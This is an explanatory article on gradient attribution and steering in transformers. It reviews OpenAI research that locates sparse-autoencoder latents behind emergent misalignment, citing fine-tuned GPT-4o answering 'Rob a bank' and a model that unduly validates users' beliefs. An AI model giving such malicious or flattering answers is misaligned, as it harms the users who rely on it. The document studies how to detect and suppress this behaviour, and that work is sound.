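# Averaged gradient attribution and the problem of finding which tokens to intervene on in a transformer

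## Tokens, activations, attribution and steering

Gradient attribution estimates how much each internal part of a language model contributed to a particular output. It is a method in mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers use gradient attribution to search thousands or millions of internal features for the few that contributed most to an output, such as a dishonest answer. They often average each feature's attribution over all the words of the text, which gives one number per feature. These averages are good for ranking features but don't show at which word a feature had its effect. A researcher who wants to suppress the top feature therefore still has to decide where, and usually suppresses it at every word.

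### Positions and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" has 14 tokens, counting the comma, and each has a numbered token position. "John" is at positions 2 and 10, and the model computes different things at each because different words come before them. When a model writes text, each token it produces takes the next position, and the model processes it like the others.

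Almost all of this research concerns transformers, the dominant design for language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. In the usual description, from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), each position has a residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds its output to. After layer 5, the stream at position 10 is the original vector for "John" plus everything the layers have added there so far. An activation is any value the model computes for a given text, whether in the stream or inside a layer. Activations change with the text, whereas the model's weights are fixed after training.

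A layer has two parts, an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) and attention. The MLP performs the same calculation separately at every position. Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. For a given position, each head calculates weights that add up to one over that position and the ones before it. The head then takes the weighted average of what it reads from those positions and adds the result to the stream at the given position. If a head at position 14 puts a weight of 0.9 on position 10, most of what it writes at 14 comes from 10.

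Attention is therefore the only route from one position to another. *Sightline* (2026), a method for tracing data through applications built on language models, bases its theory on this fact. (Some newer hybrid models replace part of the attention with state-space layers, which also move information between positions.) Attention carries information only forwards, so something the model works out at position 10 can affect the word after position 14 if a head carries it there, but nothing at position 14 can affect position 10.

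Single numbers in these vectors are poor units of study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers instead look for directions in the vector space, often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rebuild an activation vector from a few entries in a very large dictionary of directions. These entries are called SAE latents, and people can often interpret one as a concept. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) typically use a dictionary of two million latents. They measure how much of a latent's direction *d* is present at position *t* by the projection *a*ₜ · *d*, where *a*ₜ is the activation vector at that position. A latent therefore has a separate value at every token, and can, for example, be strong on "John" but absent on "store".

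### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching tests whether an activation matters by replacing it and measuring how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate the method with two prompts in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation overwritten by its saved counterpart. The experimenter then checks how the logits for "Rome" and "Paris", the model's raw scores for those next tokens, have changed, and repeats the process for other activations. Since nothing else about the second run is altered, any change in the output is an effect of the replacement. The activation can be as large as the residual stream at one layer and position, or as small as a single SAE latent.

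The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Suppose a model shows a behaviour on a "clean" prompt but not on a "corrupted" one. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the clean activation it replaces. If either of two parts is enough to produce the behaviour and each is patched separately, the first test finds both, but the second misses them because the part left intact still produces the behaviour.

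Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over many texts, so it needs no second prompt. Setting the activation to zero would be simpler, but *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that this gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the model may depend on the activation's average value. Using the average keeps whatever is constant across the texts and removes what varies. One can also ablate along a single direction *d*, which is what Dupre la Tour and Mossing have in mind for SAE latents. This sets the projection *a*ₜ · *d* to its average and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

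Researchers use steering to change a model's behaviour. They add a fixed direction, multiplied by some strength, to the activations while the model runs, or subtract it to push the behaviour the other way. They choose the layer, the strength and the token positions. All-position steering adds the same vector at the same strength at every token position in the chosen range, such as every token of the answer. The alternative is a gate, a rule for whether to steer at each token, often with a budget that caps the share of tokens steered.

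Mean ablation sets a feature to its average level, so it has no effect at a token where the feature is already at that level. Steering with a fixed vector still shifts the activation there, by the same amount as at every other token.

### From patching to gradients

Each patch requires a full run of the model. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* proposes estimating the patch's effect from a gradient instead, and the derivation needs only basic calculus.

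Take one number *x* inside the model, say the projection of an SAE latent at one token, and hold everything else fixed. Let *L*(*x*) be the loss on some completion, a measure that goes up as the completion becomes less likely. Mean ablation changes *x* to its average *x̄*. A Taylor expansion gives the loss after a change of size δ:

L(x + δ) = L(x) + L′(x) · δ + ½ L″(x) · δ² + …

Drop everything after the first-order term, put in δ = x̄ − x, and the effect of the ablation is approximately

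L(x̄) − L(x) ≈ L′(x) · (x̄ − x)

or slope times distance. Suppose that the loss happens to follow L(x) = 8 − 2x + 0.1x², that the latent's value at this token is 3, and that its average is 1. A real ablation takes the loss from L(3) = 2.9 to L(1) = 6.1, a rise of 3.2. For the estimate, the slope at 3 is −2 + 0.6 = −1.4 and the distance is −2, which makes 2.8. The missing 0.4 is the second-order term, and according to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) that term dominates the error in real models too.

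With many numbers in place of one, the slopes form a list, the gradient, and the estimate is the sum of each slope times each change. For latent *i* at token *t*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing write it as

δᵢ,ₜ = −(gₜ · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

Here gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation vector at token *t*, dᵢ is the latent's unit-length direction, and ā is the average activation. The first bracket is the slope of the loss along the latent's direction, and the second is how much more of that direction is present than average. With the earlier numbers, the score is −(−1.4) × 2 = 2.8. A positive score means that removing the feature would make the completion less likely, so the feature was supporting it. The score is zero if either the feature is at its average level or the slope is zero.

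This δᵢ,ₜ is a per-token attribution, indexed by *t* because every position has its own activation vector and its own gradient. Taking the mean over *t* removes this index and gives the averaged attribution.

Attribution marks the position where a feature was active, but the word it affected can be at a different position. This is because the gradient at a position includes every path from there to the output, including those through attention heads that carry information to later positions. A high attribution at the third token of a prompt may be due to a word the model writes fifty tokens later.

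Attribution takes far less compute than exact patching. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes slopes for the weights during training, also yields the slopes for all activations in a single backward pass. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, and one backward pass give the estimate for every component at every position. Exact patching needs one forward pass per patch, or N passes for N components (*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, 2026). Nanda compared the two methods for GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family with 48 layers and 1,200 heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, or about 1/30,000 of the compute.

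Neurons are even more numerous. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model. Measuring the exact effect of ablating each of two million SAE latents at each of 100 tokens would take 200 million runs. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses the same gradient approximation to score the connections between components, again with two forward passes and one backward pass.

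Nanda admits that such comparisons are somewhat unfair, since in practice one would patch whole layers first and then split up the ones that matter, rather than patch everything. Kramár and colleagues also use the estimates as a filter. They rank all components by attribution, then actually patch those at the top of the list. Attribution gives a separate score for every position without extra runs, so averaging over positions isn't needed to save compute.

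### Why "which token" depends on the layer

Nanda illustrates patching with the sentence about John and Mary. The task is indirect object identification, in which a sentence names two people, repeats one of them, and should continue with the other. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

The clean prompt was "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the right answer is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, the second "John" became "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Nanda measured the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". For each layer and position, he ran the model on the corrupted prompt, replaced the residual stream at the start of that layer and at that position with the one from the clean run, and recorded how far the logit difference moved back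 towards "Mary".

In the early layers, only patching position 10, the second name, restores "Mary". Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to position 14, the final "to", and stays there in later layers. Patching the words in between, "gave the bag", does not restore "Mary" at any layer.

The setup guarantees parts of this result. The prompts are identical up to position 9, and information only moves forwards, so the activations up to there are also identical and patching them changes nothing. At the bottom of the network, the prompts differ only at position 10, and at the top, the model predicts the next word from position 14. The informative result is that, in the middle layers, the information moves directly from position 10 to position 14 within about two layers.

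Wang and colleagues had already found the heads that carry information about the repeated name to the last token. Their circuit, a small set of components and connections that reproduces a behaviour, has 26 attention heads. Some act at the second "John", where they attend to the first and record that the name is repeated. Four others, two in layer 7 and two in layer 8, act at the last token. They put an average attention weight of 0.51 on the second "John" and carry over the information that this name should not be the output. Heads in layers 9 and 10, also at the last token, then copy the remaining name into the output. Each head matters at particular positions, and the circuit includes only 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

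The patching result alone would not have established all that. As Nanda points out, it shows where the information about the second name is, but not what the model does with it there. The model could detect the repetition at position 10 and pass on the result, or it could pass the name itself to position 14 and compare it with the others there. Patching would look the same in either case. The work on individual heads showed that the model does the former.

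Which token mattered in this sentence therefore depends on the layer. At layer 3 it is the second "John", and at layer 10 it is the final "to". A list of important tokens is valid for the layer it came from, so two researchers who trained SAEs on those two layers could find high attributions for the same fact at different words and both be right. The layer also affects where to intervene. Changing the final "to" at layer 3 is too early, because the information has not arrived there yet, and changing the second "John" at layer 10 is too late.

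### Adding attributions within a layer

Nanda gives a rule for when attributions can be added. The attributions of all the heads in layer 7 add up to the attribution of that attention layer, and a head's attributions at each token position add up to its attribution over the whole text. The attributions of a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 cannot be added in this way.

The reason lies in what depends on what. Take the 14 residual-stream vectors as they enter layer 8. All of them come out of layer 7, and none of them is computed from another of the 14. One can change the vector at position 10 and the vector at position 14 stays as it was, until the attention in layer 8 mixes them. To the rest of the model they are 14 separate inputs, and the first-order estimate for changing several inputs at once is the sum of the estimates for each. ("Within a layer" has to mean at the same point in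 the layer. The vectors that leave layer 8 do depend on the ones that entered it.)

Suppose the loss is 5 − 3p − q, where p and q are a feature's values at two positions in one layer. Both values are 1, and ablation sets them to 0. The attributions are 3 and 1, and ablating both raises the loss by 4. If the loss were instead 5 − 3pq, so that the model needs the feature in both places, each attribution would be 3, but ablating both would raise the loss by only 3. The attributions' sum of 6 is then a bad estimate because the slope is a poor guide to a change of that size, not because anything was counted twice.

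Adding up attributions across layers can count the same effect more than once. Suppose a feature has value u = 1 at some position in layer 7, and the residual stream carries it unchanged to layer 8, where we call its value v. If the loss is 5 − 3v, setting u, v or both to 0 raises the loss by 3, yet the two attributions sum to 6. Real patches behave in the same way. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a patch in a late layer already contains the effects of all the layers below. In the sentence about John and Mary, the second name holds the deciding information from layer 0 to about layer 6, so a total over those layers would count one fact about seven times.

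## OpenAI's search for the latents behind misaligned answers

Dupre la Tour and Mossing look for the latents responsible for an OpenAI model's harmful answers. They rank latents by their attribution averaged over the prompt, then steer with each of the top ones to check that it affects the answers. The averaging discards token positions, and the steering almost certainly acts on every token.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

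The team's earlier method used no gradients. It grew out of work on emergent misalignment, an effect that Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on insecure code (fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised dataset), and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect with bad advice. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with "Rob a bank." (This is Miles Wang's team at OpenAI, not the Wang and colleagues who traced the circuit for John and Mary.)

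To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside the model, OpenAI's researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the residual stream at GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and averaged each latent's activation over all tokens outside the system message. They took the 1,000 latents whose average rose most after fine-tuning as candidates.

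Wang and colleagues then steered GPT-4o with each candidate at a fixed strength. They tried the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 times the typical size of an activation in that layer, and for each chose the highest strength that kept the incoherence score at or below 10%. Ten latents stood out because adding them to GPT-4o made its answers misaligned and subtracting them from the fine-tuned models improved the answers. The team called the strongest the "toxic persona" latent, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

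Each latent's number is its rank by rise in activation. The toxic persona latent was number 10, and the other nine on the final list were numbers 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. None of the nine latents whose activation rose most made the list, and testing only the top 100 would have found four of the ten.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned four models and sorted by hand the 200 latents with the highest and lowest shifts. Most appeared unrelated to alignment and tracked things like conversation structure or particular tokens.

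Dupre la Tour and Mossing set out to fix this weakness. Fine-tuning can change a latent's activation even if the latent doesn't cause the behaviour, and it may only slightly change the activation of a latent that does. The comparison also needs two closely related models, one with the behaviour and one without, and an auditor may not have both.

### From paired answers to a ranked list

The attribution method can find candidate latents with a single model, as long as the model misbehaves only some of the time. Dupre la Tour and Mossing sample several answers to the same prompt and pick a completion C that shows the behaviour and a completion C′ that does not.

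They score a completion by its log-loss. The model gives each token of the completion a probability, based on the prompt and the tokens before it, and the log-loss is minus the sum of the natural logarithms of these probabilities. A three-token completion with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a total probability of 0.01 and a log-loss of about 4.6. If removing a latent raises the log-loss by 0.69, the completion becomes half as likely. Many programs divide the log-loss by the number of tokens, which only changes the scale for a given completion.

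One forward and one backward pass over the prompt and C then give every latent's attribution at every token of the prompt:

δᵢ,ₜ = −(gₜ · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

For simplicity, Dupre la Tour and Mossing's formula uses only the projection and leaves out the SAE's encoder, which normally determines which latents are on. In the SAE that Wang and colleagues used, only 64 of the 2.1 million latents are on at any one token. Almost any direction has a nonzero projection on almost any vector, so the formula can give a latent a small attribution at tokens where the encoder would leave it off.

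Next they take the mean of δᵢ,ₜ over the tokens of the prompt, which leaves one number per latent for C. They do the same for C′ and subtract:

Δᵢ = meanₜ(δᵢ,ₜ for C) − meanₜ(δᵢ,ₜ for C′)

They call this Δ-attribution. The subtraction removes whatever supports both answers equally, such as a latent for writing in English. It also has a consequence that they don't spell out. Both completions follow the same prompt, and attention carries information only forwards, so the activations at the prompt tokens are identical in the two runs. Only the gradients differ. Writing g′ₜ for the gradient from C′, the difference becomes

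Δᵢ = −meanₜ[((gₜ − g′ₜ) · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)]

So each latent was exactly as active before the bad answer as before the good one, and a difference in activity can't explain a high score. The model wrote different answers because it picks each token at random according to the probabilities, and Δᵢ estimates how far the latent shifted those probabilities towards C.

Suppose a latent's projection at some token is 2 above average, and the slope of the loss along its direction is −0.3 for the bad answer and +0.1 for the good one. Its attributions are then 0.6 and −0.2, a difference of 0.8. By this estimate, reducing the projection at that token to its average would multiply the odds of the bad answer against the good one by e^−0.8, or about 0.45.

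The last step before steering is to average Δᵢ over many pairs from different prompts and keep the 100 latents with the highest averages. Scoring all two million latents on 35 pairs takes 70 forward and 70 backward passes.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish attribution from the gradient alone. The gradient finds latents that could push the model towards a completion if their activation increased. Attribution also requires the latent to be active on the prompt, so it finds latents that did push the model towards the completion. They therefore recommend using completions sampled from the model itself rather than text someone else wrote.

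The OpenAI researchers use the plain formula and rely on steering to catch its errors. They also mention refinements, such as integrated gradients, for cases where the slope changes between the latent's actual value and its average.

### Two case studies

The first model had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers and took the top 100 latents by Δ-attribution. To get a rough idea of what each latent represents, they looked for the vocabulary tokens whose output vectors point most nearly in the same direction as the latent. These tokens included "outrage" for the top latent, "murdering" for the second, "fraudulent" for the fourth and "satan" for the fourteenth.

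They then steered with each of the 100 latents. They subtracted the latent's direction from the misaligned model to see if its answers improved, or added it to a model with no misaligned behaviour to see if its answers got worse. GPT-5 graded the new answers. Many of the latents changed the answers as expected, and by more than random latents typically do.

For comparison, they also took the top 100 latents by difference in activation between the misaligned and the aligned model, which is how the earlier method picks candidates. Fewer of these latents could steer the models towards or away from misalignment, and the average change was smaller. Narrow fine-tuning should favour the earlier method, because little else in the model has changed. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the method to do worse still after broader training.

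In the second case study, the model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. With 148 pairs of answers, attribution again found more latents that could steer the behaviour, and their average effect was again larger.

The same latent ranked first by Δ-attribution in both case studies. Steering with it also increased the bad behaviour more than steering with any other latent tested, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. These are presumably percentage points, since the model in the first test initially showed no misalignment. In ordinary web text, the latent is most active on long political arguments. Steering a model with it produced aggressive and inflammatory answers, and the researchers named it the "provocative" latent.

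They found this convergence surprising, and it is good evidence that the ranking works. Twice, with different prompts, the average ranked the same latent first out of two million, and that latent turned out to have the largest effect. But the web passages only suggest what the latent responds to in general. They don't show which words in the 35 or 148 prompts activated it, or at which of those words it influenced the answer.

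Independent work on other models also supports choosing latents by attribution. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared attribution with several statistical scores, using SAEs for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. In one example, chosen afterwards as an illustration, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that a statistical importance score ranked first barely changed this probability. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter of the size. The gradient estimate was close to the actual change in both cases.

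Across all of Guo and colleagues' single-latent ablations that had any effect, the gradient estimate predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases, compared with only 17–35% for a linear probe, which is a straight-line fit of the output to the latent's activation. They point out that the probe can fail because it reads only the last token. If a latent is active earlier in the prompt but inactive at the end, the probe predicts that removing it will do nothing. The gradient estimate avoids this error. These experiments used the probability of a known answer, which is a much simpler target than whether a long reply is malicious, but they show that attribution selects latents with larger effects.

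### Reasons for averaging over tokens

Dupre la Tour and Mossing defend the average by comparing their method with saliency maps, an older technique that scores each pixel of an image by its influence on a classifier. A pixel in the top left corner may be sky in one photograph and a dog's ear in the next, so its average score over many photographs would mean little. An SAE latent has the same direction at every token and in every prompt, so one can average its attribution over tokens and prompts to reduce the noise from the particular ones chosen.

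If the scores from different pairs vary independently, averaging over 35 pairs reduces the random error to about a sixth of the error for one pair, and averaging over 148 pairs reduces it to about a twelfth. The gain from averaging over the tokens of a single prompt is harder to estimate, because their attributions all come from the same loss on the same completion and are unlikely to be independent.

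Dropping the position before combining prompts also makes practical sense, because the prompts differ in length and wording, so the seventh token of one has no counterpart in another. Averaging the 35 prompts position by position would first require deciding which tokens correspond, for example the last token of each question.

Some latents may not have a precise location. Wang and colleagues noticed that many of the ten latents that controlled misalignment seem to encode a property of a long stretch of text, such as its sarcastic tone. The individual tokens that activate them have no obvious connection with that property. The toxic persona latent's highest activations are often not on the words a reader would pick as most revealing. An average suits a latent like this, and someone who looked for its effect at its highest activation could easily choose the wrong token.

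Δᵢ is the same whether a latent had its effect at the first word of the question or the last, and averaging over pairs also removes information about which prompt the effect came from. Attributions of opposite sign at different tokens can also cancel. The per-token scores could be kept, however, and for the provocative latent they could be listed for each of the 35 prompts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't discuss localisation, which was not their aim.

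### Where the steering acts

Steering requires choosing which token positions to add the vector to. Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't state which tokens they steered, but Wang and colleagues, whose work they build on, added the latent's direction "to all token activations in the layer where the SAE was trained". In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a companion post from the same month, Dupre la Tour also steers at all tokens, with a strength of 0.4 times the median size of the activations. Outside OpenAI, *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a method for preventing emergent misalignment, screens its candidate latents by steering at every token position in the sequence.

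If adding a latent's direction at every token changes the answers, that direction can affect the behaviour, but the result doesn't show at which token. The answers would change whether the latent matters only at one word of the question, only at the marker that opens the model's reply, or at every word of the reply. The experiment compares different latents at the same positions, so locating the effect would require another test that keeps the latent fixed and varies the positions.

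This would be an obvious thing to try on one latent in the companion post. Dupre la Tour looked there for latents whose activation fell after fine-tuning on bad advice. The one that fell most, which he calls the "assistant persona" latent, seems to represent the model's ordinary helpful-assistant manner. It is most active on the last token of the marker that opens every assistant message, where it is also the most active latent in the dictionary. It is slightly active on "ChatGPT" in the system prompt, "you" in the user's message, and many tokens of the reply.

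Steering with this latent brought both the misalignment score and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, which is about as good a result as this test could give. However, the latent peaks clearly at a single token, the opening marker, while the steering was applied equally to every token. OpenAI did not report a run that steered only at the marker, so it is unclear whether restoring the latent there would have been enough or whether the effect depends on steering during the reply.

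Steering also differs from mean ablation, the intervention whose effect attribution estimates. Suppose a latent's average activation is 1, and its activation is 3 on one token of the prompt and 1 on all the others. Mean ablation lowers the activation to 1 on that token and leaves the others unchanged. Steering by subtracting 2 everywhere also lowers it to 1 on that token, but lowers it to −1 on the others, which may be below any value the latent takes in normal text. If the answers improve, the cause could be the change on that one token or the changes on the others.

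Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish between latents that could cause a behaviour, which steering can identify, and latents that did cause it, which attribution is meant to find. Adding the provocative latent to a well-behaved model produced a 53% increase in misalignment, which is strong evidence that the latent could cause misalignment. Subtracting a latent from the misaligned model comes closer to showing that it did, but with the complication just described.

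Mossing has since co-authored an Anthropic paper on another way of reading activations, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). In this method, one language model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second learns to rebuild the activation from the description. Each description covers one token's activation. It describes what the activation contains but doesn't estimate how much that content affected the output.

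Another difficulty with the 2025 method is that Dupre la Tour and Mossing calculate attribution only over the prompt, while steering at all tokens presumably includes the tokens the model generates. Leaving out the reply does keep a latent for hostile language from scoring highly just because the model has already begun a hostile answer. But one of Wang and colleagues' test questions, "I need money, and quick. Brainstorm 10 ideas.", is about a dozen tokens long, and a reply with ten ideas could easily run to 300. Over 95% of the steered positions would then have no calculated attribution. A latent could rank first because of its effect at the prompt tokens and pass the steering test because of its effect at the reply tokens.

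## A four-token example: what the average keeps and what it loses

A four-token prompt is short enough for readers to check by hand what averaging does to the attributions. This example uses one latent in one layer, with hypothetical attributions δ₁ to δ₄ at the four tokens. As in Dupre la Tour and Mossing's formula, a positive value means ablating the latent at that token should raise the loss, which makes the completion less likely.

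### The sum estimates an ablation at every token

Ablating the latent at token *t* subtracts ((aₜ − ā) · d) d from the activation vector, which is however much of the direction *d* the vector contains beyond the average. Suppose a researcher does this at all four tokens in the same run. As the four vectors are separate inputs to the rest of the model, their first-order effects add up:

ΔL ≈ Σₜ gₜ · [−((aₜ − ā) · d) d] = Σₜ −(gₜ · d) × ((aₜ − ā) · d) = Σₜ δₜ

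The sum of a latent's per-token attributions therefore estimates the effect of ablating that latent at every position of the layer at once. The average is this sum divided by the number of tokens T. Since T is the same for every latent in a given prompt, ranking latents by the average also ranks them by this estimated effect. A researcher who plans to ablate latents at every position doesn't need the per-token values.

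Guo and colleagues define an attribution as the first-order effect of a specified intervention, and they write the ablation of a latent as one edit with a separate piece for each position. By this definition, a latent has one attribution for ablation everywhere, another for ablation at token 3 only, and another for steering.

Dividing by T matters when prompts differ in length, but hardly matters when their lengths are similar. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which traces networks of SAE latents, sums effects over the positions of varied text and then averages over examples, whereas Dupre la Tour and Mossing average over tokens first. Suppose one prompt has 10 tokens and another has 100. Latent P has a total attribution of 0.8 on the short prompt and 0 on the long one, while latent Q has 0 on the short prompt and 2 on the long one. Averaging the sums gives 0.4 for P and 1.0 for Q. Averaging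 the per-token means gives 0.04 for P and 0.01 for Q, which reverses their order. Only the averaged sums estimate the mean effect of ablating each latent at every position. Averaging the per-token means gives an effect in the short prompt ten times as much weight as an equal effect in the long one.

### One number can't be turned back into four

Three latents with different patterns show what the average leaves out:

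| Latent | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Sum | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

A and B have the same average, and ablating either one at all four tokens should raise the loss by 0.8. Their effects differ when they are ablated at fewer tokens. Ablating A at token 1 alone has the full effect, and ablating it at any other token has none. Each token contributes a quarter of B's effect, so getting the full effect requires ablating B at all four.

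No formula can recover the pattern from the average. If the average is 0.2, three of the four values can be anything, as long as the fourth brings the sum to 0.8. With T tokens, T − 1 of the values are free. Knowing the latent's activation at each token helps a little, because its attribution is zero wherever it is at its average activation. If it differs from that average at only one token, that token accounts for the whole sum. If it differs at two or more, we can't tell from the activations alone how the sum is divided among those tokens, or whether their attributions all have the same sign.

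C's average is a quarter of A's or B's, so C ranks below them. Yet ablating C at token 1 alone should raise the loss by 0.9, more than any choice of tokens achieves for A or B. Ablating C everywhere raises the loss by only 0.2, because ablating it at token 2 lowers the loss by 0.8. Ablating C at tokens 1, 3 and 4 gives the largest rise, 1.0, which is five times the rise from ablating it everywhere.

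This cancellation can also hide C from a researcher who keeps only the top 100 latents by average and then looks at their per-token values. Averaging the absolute values would rank C first, with 0.45 against 0.2 for the others, but it would also stop random errors from partly cancelling, as they do in a signed average. C is also an extreme case. Its absolute values add up to 1.8 and its signed values to 0.2, so 89% cancels, whereas *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measured 7–13% cancellation for connections between components in five models.

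### Effects at one token in a long prompt

Latent A has an effect of 0.8 at one token and zero at the other three, so its average effect is 0.2. If the prompt had 400 tokens and the effect were zero at all the others, the average would be 0.002, even though ablating the latent at that one token would have the same effect as before.

This dilution wouldn't change the ranking within a prompt if the attributions were exact, because every latent's sum is divided by the same 400, but noise can change it. Suppose each per-token attribution has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging over T tokens divides A's total attribution by T, but divides the error's standard deviation by only √T. For four tokens, that standard deviation is 0.05/√4 = 0.025, well below A's average of 0.2. For 400 tokens, it is 0.05/√400 = 0.0025, which is larger than A's average of 0.002.

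By contrast, if a latent like B has an attribution of 0.2 at each of 400 tokens, its average stays at 0.2 while the error falls to 0.0025. So averaging over tokens reduces noise, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing intend, when an effect is spread over much of the prompt, but it makes the estimate noisier relative to its size when the effect is at a single token. Averaging over many pairs of answers doesn't have this drawback if the latent has a similar effect in each pair, even if the effect is at a different token each time.

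Effects concentrated at single tokens seem likely in real text, because models don't store information evenly across tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) acknowledges this unevenness when discussing its own method, which averages a model's activations over a whole turn of conversation and so weights every token equally. It cites earlier findings that the activation at a full stop summarises the preceding sentence, and that information about a person or place with a long name gathers at the name's last token. These findings concern what activations contain, not how much they affect the output, but a later layer that uses the sentence summary would presumably read it from the full stop.

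### Adding a feature is different from removing it

Attribution estimates the effect of ablation, but researchers usually follow it with steering, and the two interventions' effects can depend on different tokens. In the example below, *x* is how far the latent's activity at a token is above its average, and *s* is how much the loss falls for each unit of the latent's direction added at that token. In the earlier formula's notation, *s* is −(gₜ · d), and the attribution is *s* times *x*.

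| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activity above average, *x* | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Fall in loss per unit added, *s* | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | |
| Attribution, *x* × *s* | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Fall in loss from adding 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Ablating the latent at every token raises the loss by 0.2, all of it through token 1. Adding 1 at every token lowers the loss by 0.3, but token 1 contributes only 0.1 of that. The largest contribution comes from token 2, where the attribution is zero because the latent wasn't active. Adding 1 at token 2 alone would lower the loss by 0.5, more than steering everywhere, because steering at token 3 raises the loss. A researcher who chose the token with the highest attribution would steer at token 1 and lower the loss by only 0.1.

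The choice of where to add a feature should depend on *s*, which comes from the same backward pass as the attribution. To remove an existing feature, the relevant quantity is *x* × *s*. Subtracting 2 at every token is not a substitute for removal, because it would raise the loss by 0.6, three times as much as ablation.

Attribution and steering can even differ in sign. If the latent is instead active only at token 3, so that *x* is (0, 0, 2, 0), the attributions become (0, 0, −0.6, 0). Adding 1 at every token still lowers the loss by 0.3, because the slopes haven't changed. A researcher would conclude from the attribution that the latent made the completion less likely, and from the steering that it makes the completion more likely, and each conclusion would be correct for its own intervention.

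A standard identity shows when the two agree:

mean(*x* × *s*) = mean(*x*) × mean(*s*) + cov(*x*, *s*)

The effect of all-position steering depends only on mean(*s*). The averaged attribution also depends on the covariance, which measures whether the latent tends to be more active at the tokens where it has more influence. In the table, the product of the means is 0.5 × 0.075 = 0.0375 and the covariance is 0.0125, which add up to the average of 0.05. If the latent were equally active at every token, the covariance would be zero and the averaged attribution would be proportional to the effect of steering.

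Guo and colleagues derive a similar split for ablation, with the covariance taken across prompts at each position. The covariance can have either sign, and in their experiments it was larger than the other term for a substantial share of the latents. They expect this mainly for latents that are rarely active. The covariance is zero for steering because the edit is the same for every prompt.

Other evidence shows that activity and influence often don't match. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave SAE latents in two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. For each latent, they first listed the 20 vocabulary tokens that its direction promotes most. The input score is the fraction of the latent's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they boosted the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much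 the listed tokens gained in rank and probability.

Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. Those with high input scores were mostly in the first half of the layers, and those with high output scores were mostly in the last third. One latent in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but steering with it either did nothing useful or produced "school" repeatedly. Another, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at the right strength made the model write coherently about hair. Discarding latents with low output scores improved SAE steering two- to threefold on a benchmark.

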